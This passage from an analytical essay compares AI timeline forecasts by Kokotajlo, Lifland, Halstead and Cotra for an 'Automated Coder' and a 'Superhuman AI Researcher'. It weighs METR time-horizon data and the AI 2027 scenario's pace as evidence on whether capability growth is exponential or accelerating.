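The agreement between the three dates is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts. The anchors determine only how much effective compute is needed. The same projections of compute, staffing and software progress then convert that amount into a date, so a mistake in any of them would move all three dates together. The same person also chose both the required horizon and the required revenue. The group acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift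 inputs.

The agreement among the three anchors is some evidence about the curve. If Kokotajlo's value of d were badly wrong, the time horizon anchor should differ from the other two, unless an error in his required horizon happened to offset the error in d.

Kokotajlo's fourth method was to assume that events follow *AI 2027* at a slower pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates are consistent with the original scenario placing its arrival about 20 months after publication in April 2025, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33. This method led him to move his overall forecast one month earlier. But he helped write the scenario, and slowing it down keeps its accelerating shape, so this isn't independent support either.

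### How the forecasters' dates have moved

The table gives each forecaster's overall median for the Automated Coder, after any adjustments to the model's output.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, measures the change in forecasts from late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland, slightly earlier than the December figures. The main reasons it lists are changes to the growth rate and the required time horizon, not to the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the required horizon from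 three years to one.

Personal judgement can move a forecast date as much as the shape of the curve does. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a date of late 2030, but he moved his median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of data. That shift is about as large as the 20-month effect of the curve's shape in the *AI 2027* model.

The medians also don't show how uncertain each forecaster is. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave 80% ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead, and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. The early ends differ by at most five months and the late ends by up to 40 years.

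### The November forecasts

In November, Lifland and colleagues focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with this AI would rather lose all its human researchers than rely on a team of the world's best researchers without AI. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. An AI that replaces all researchers can also do their coding, so the November forecast implies the Automated Coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too.

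They used several methods, which make different assumptions about growth.

| Method | Growth assumed | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace continues | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reported uplift | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | Gain per point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
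| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7x speed-up | Automation speeds up research further | February 2027 |

The dates span about a year and a half, and several methods give 2027 without any further acceleration. The forecasters' change of mind therefore depends more on how fast AI is already improving than on the future curve. The last method is especially sensitive to recent data. If the forecasters keep only runs in which AI's speed-up was also 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moves later, because growth in those runs is slower than in typical runs that reach 1.7x by November.

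METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest influence on these forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the redacted report was "missing too much".

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters reacted too quickly. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but now thinks extra compute for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration. If so, AI itself contributed less than 1.7x, and the forecasters kept the wrong model runs. He also points out that faster AI research doesn't show how easily an AI that excels at research could surpass experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect.

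In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't involved in its Anthropic report, considers a more extreme curve. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

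### Old curves against later time horizons

Past forecasts give a little evidence about the curve's shape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about one hour in February 2025. The table extends three curves from that point to April 2026 and compares them with METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Curve | 50% horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 4 hours |
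| Doubling every 4 months | 11 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 12 hours |
| METR's estimate | 17 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The seven-month exponential was clearly too slow. The other two curves are almost equal and both fall within METR's interval, so this result supports faster growth but doesn't show whether the growth rate is still rising.

The AI Futures Project also published a simplified accelerating curve for *AI 2027*, in which the 80% horizon reached about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only about 25 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was three to four hours in April 2026, when the curve was already above four hours. These results are evidence against that steep curve, but weaker evidence against milder acceleration. Lifland thought GPT-5's result didn't strongly contradict even the original model's accelerating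 path to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

Naam calculated time horizons at 80% success for real research tasks at OpenAI. These fall even further short of the scenario and support slower growth, but OpenAI's figures show a much faster trend at 50% success.

### At 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace

The AI Futures Project has also compared *AI 2027* with events across many measures, including benchmarks, revenue and uplift. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August its estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Some of the increase may be due to its having dropped some older predictions from the comparison. Uplift lagged far behind the other measures, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

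The August result slightly favours slower growth than *AI 2027* assumed, but it can't distinguish a slower accelerating curve from an exponential. Suppose a quantity first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If it grows at 75% of that speed, it doubles 2.9 times in 16 months, about the same as an exponential with a doubling time of 5.4 months. After another 16 months, the accelerating quantity would be about 2.5 times as large as the exponential one.

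In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the August result, because it compares only one measure and uses METR's estimate for one company. Still, such a large speed-up was very unlikely under even their most aggressive August forecast. Of the results so far, this one most favours superexponential growth, but it depends on that one estimate, which METR considers very uncertain.

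Kokotajlo had expected a slowdown within a year or two of December 2025, but it hadn't appeared by November 2026. This is weak evidence against a flattening curve, because about half of the two-year period remained.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. By early March, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December.

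All these figures fit exponentials with different doubling times. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, the time horizon would reach 19 hours by December 2026 if it doubled every seven months, 43 hours at METR's 131-day rate for models since 2023, and 116 hours at its 89-day rate for models since 2024. Benjamin Todd used ECI scores to estimate that the best available models had a horizon of 30 to 40 hours in November 2026, and the 131-day rate gives 37 hours for that month. So far, the January forecast looks too low and the March guess may prove too high. Todd's estimate slightly favours a steady exponential at the 131-day rate, but only if ECI and time horizon are still related as before.

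Cotra also made an easy and a hard prediction in each of five areas. She gave the easy ones an 80% chance of coming true by the end of 2026 and the hard ones 20%. When she reviewed them in August, AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad but was still far from organising a wedding by itself. She judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She cautioned that she had chosen these milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.
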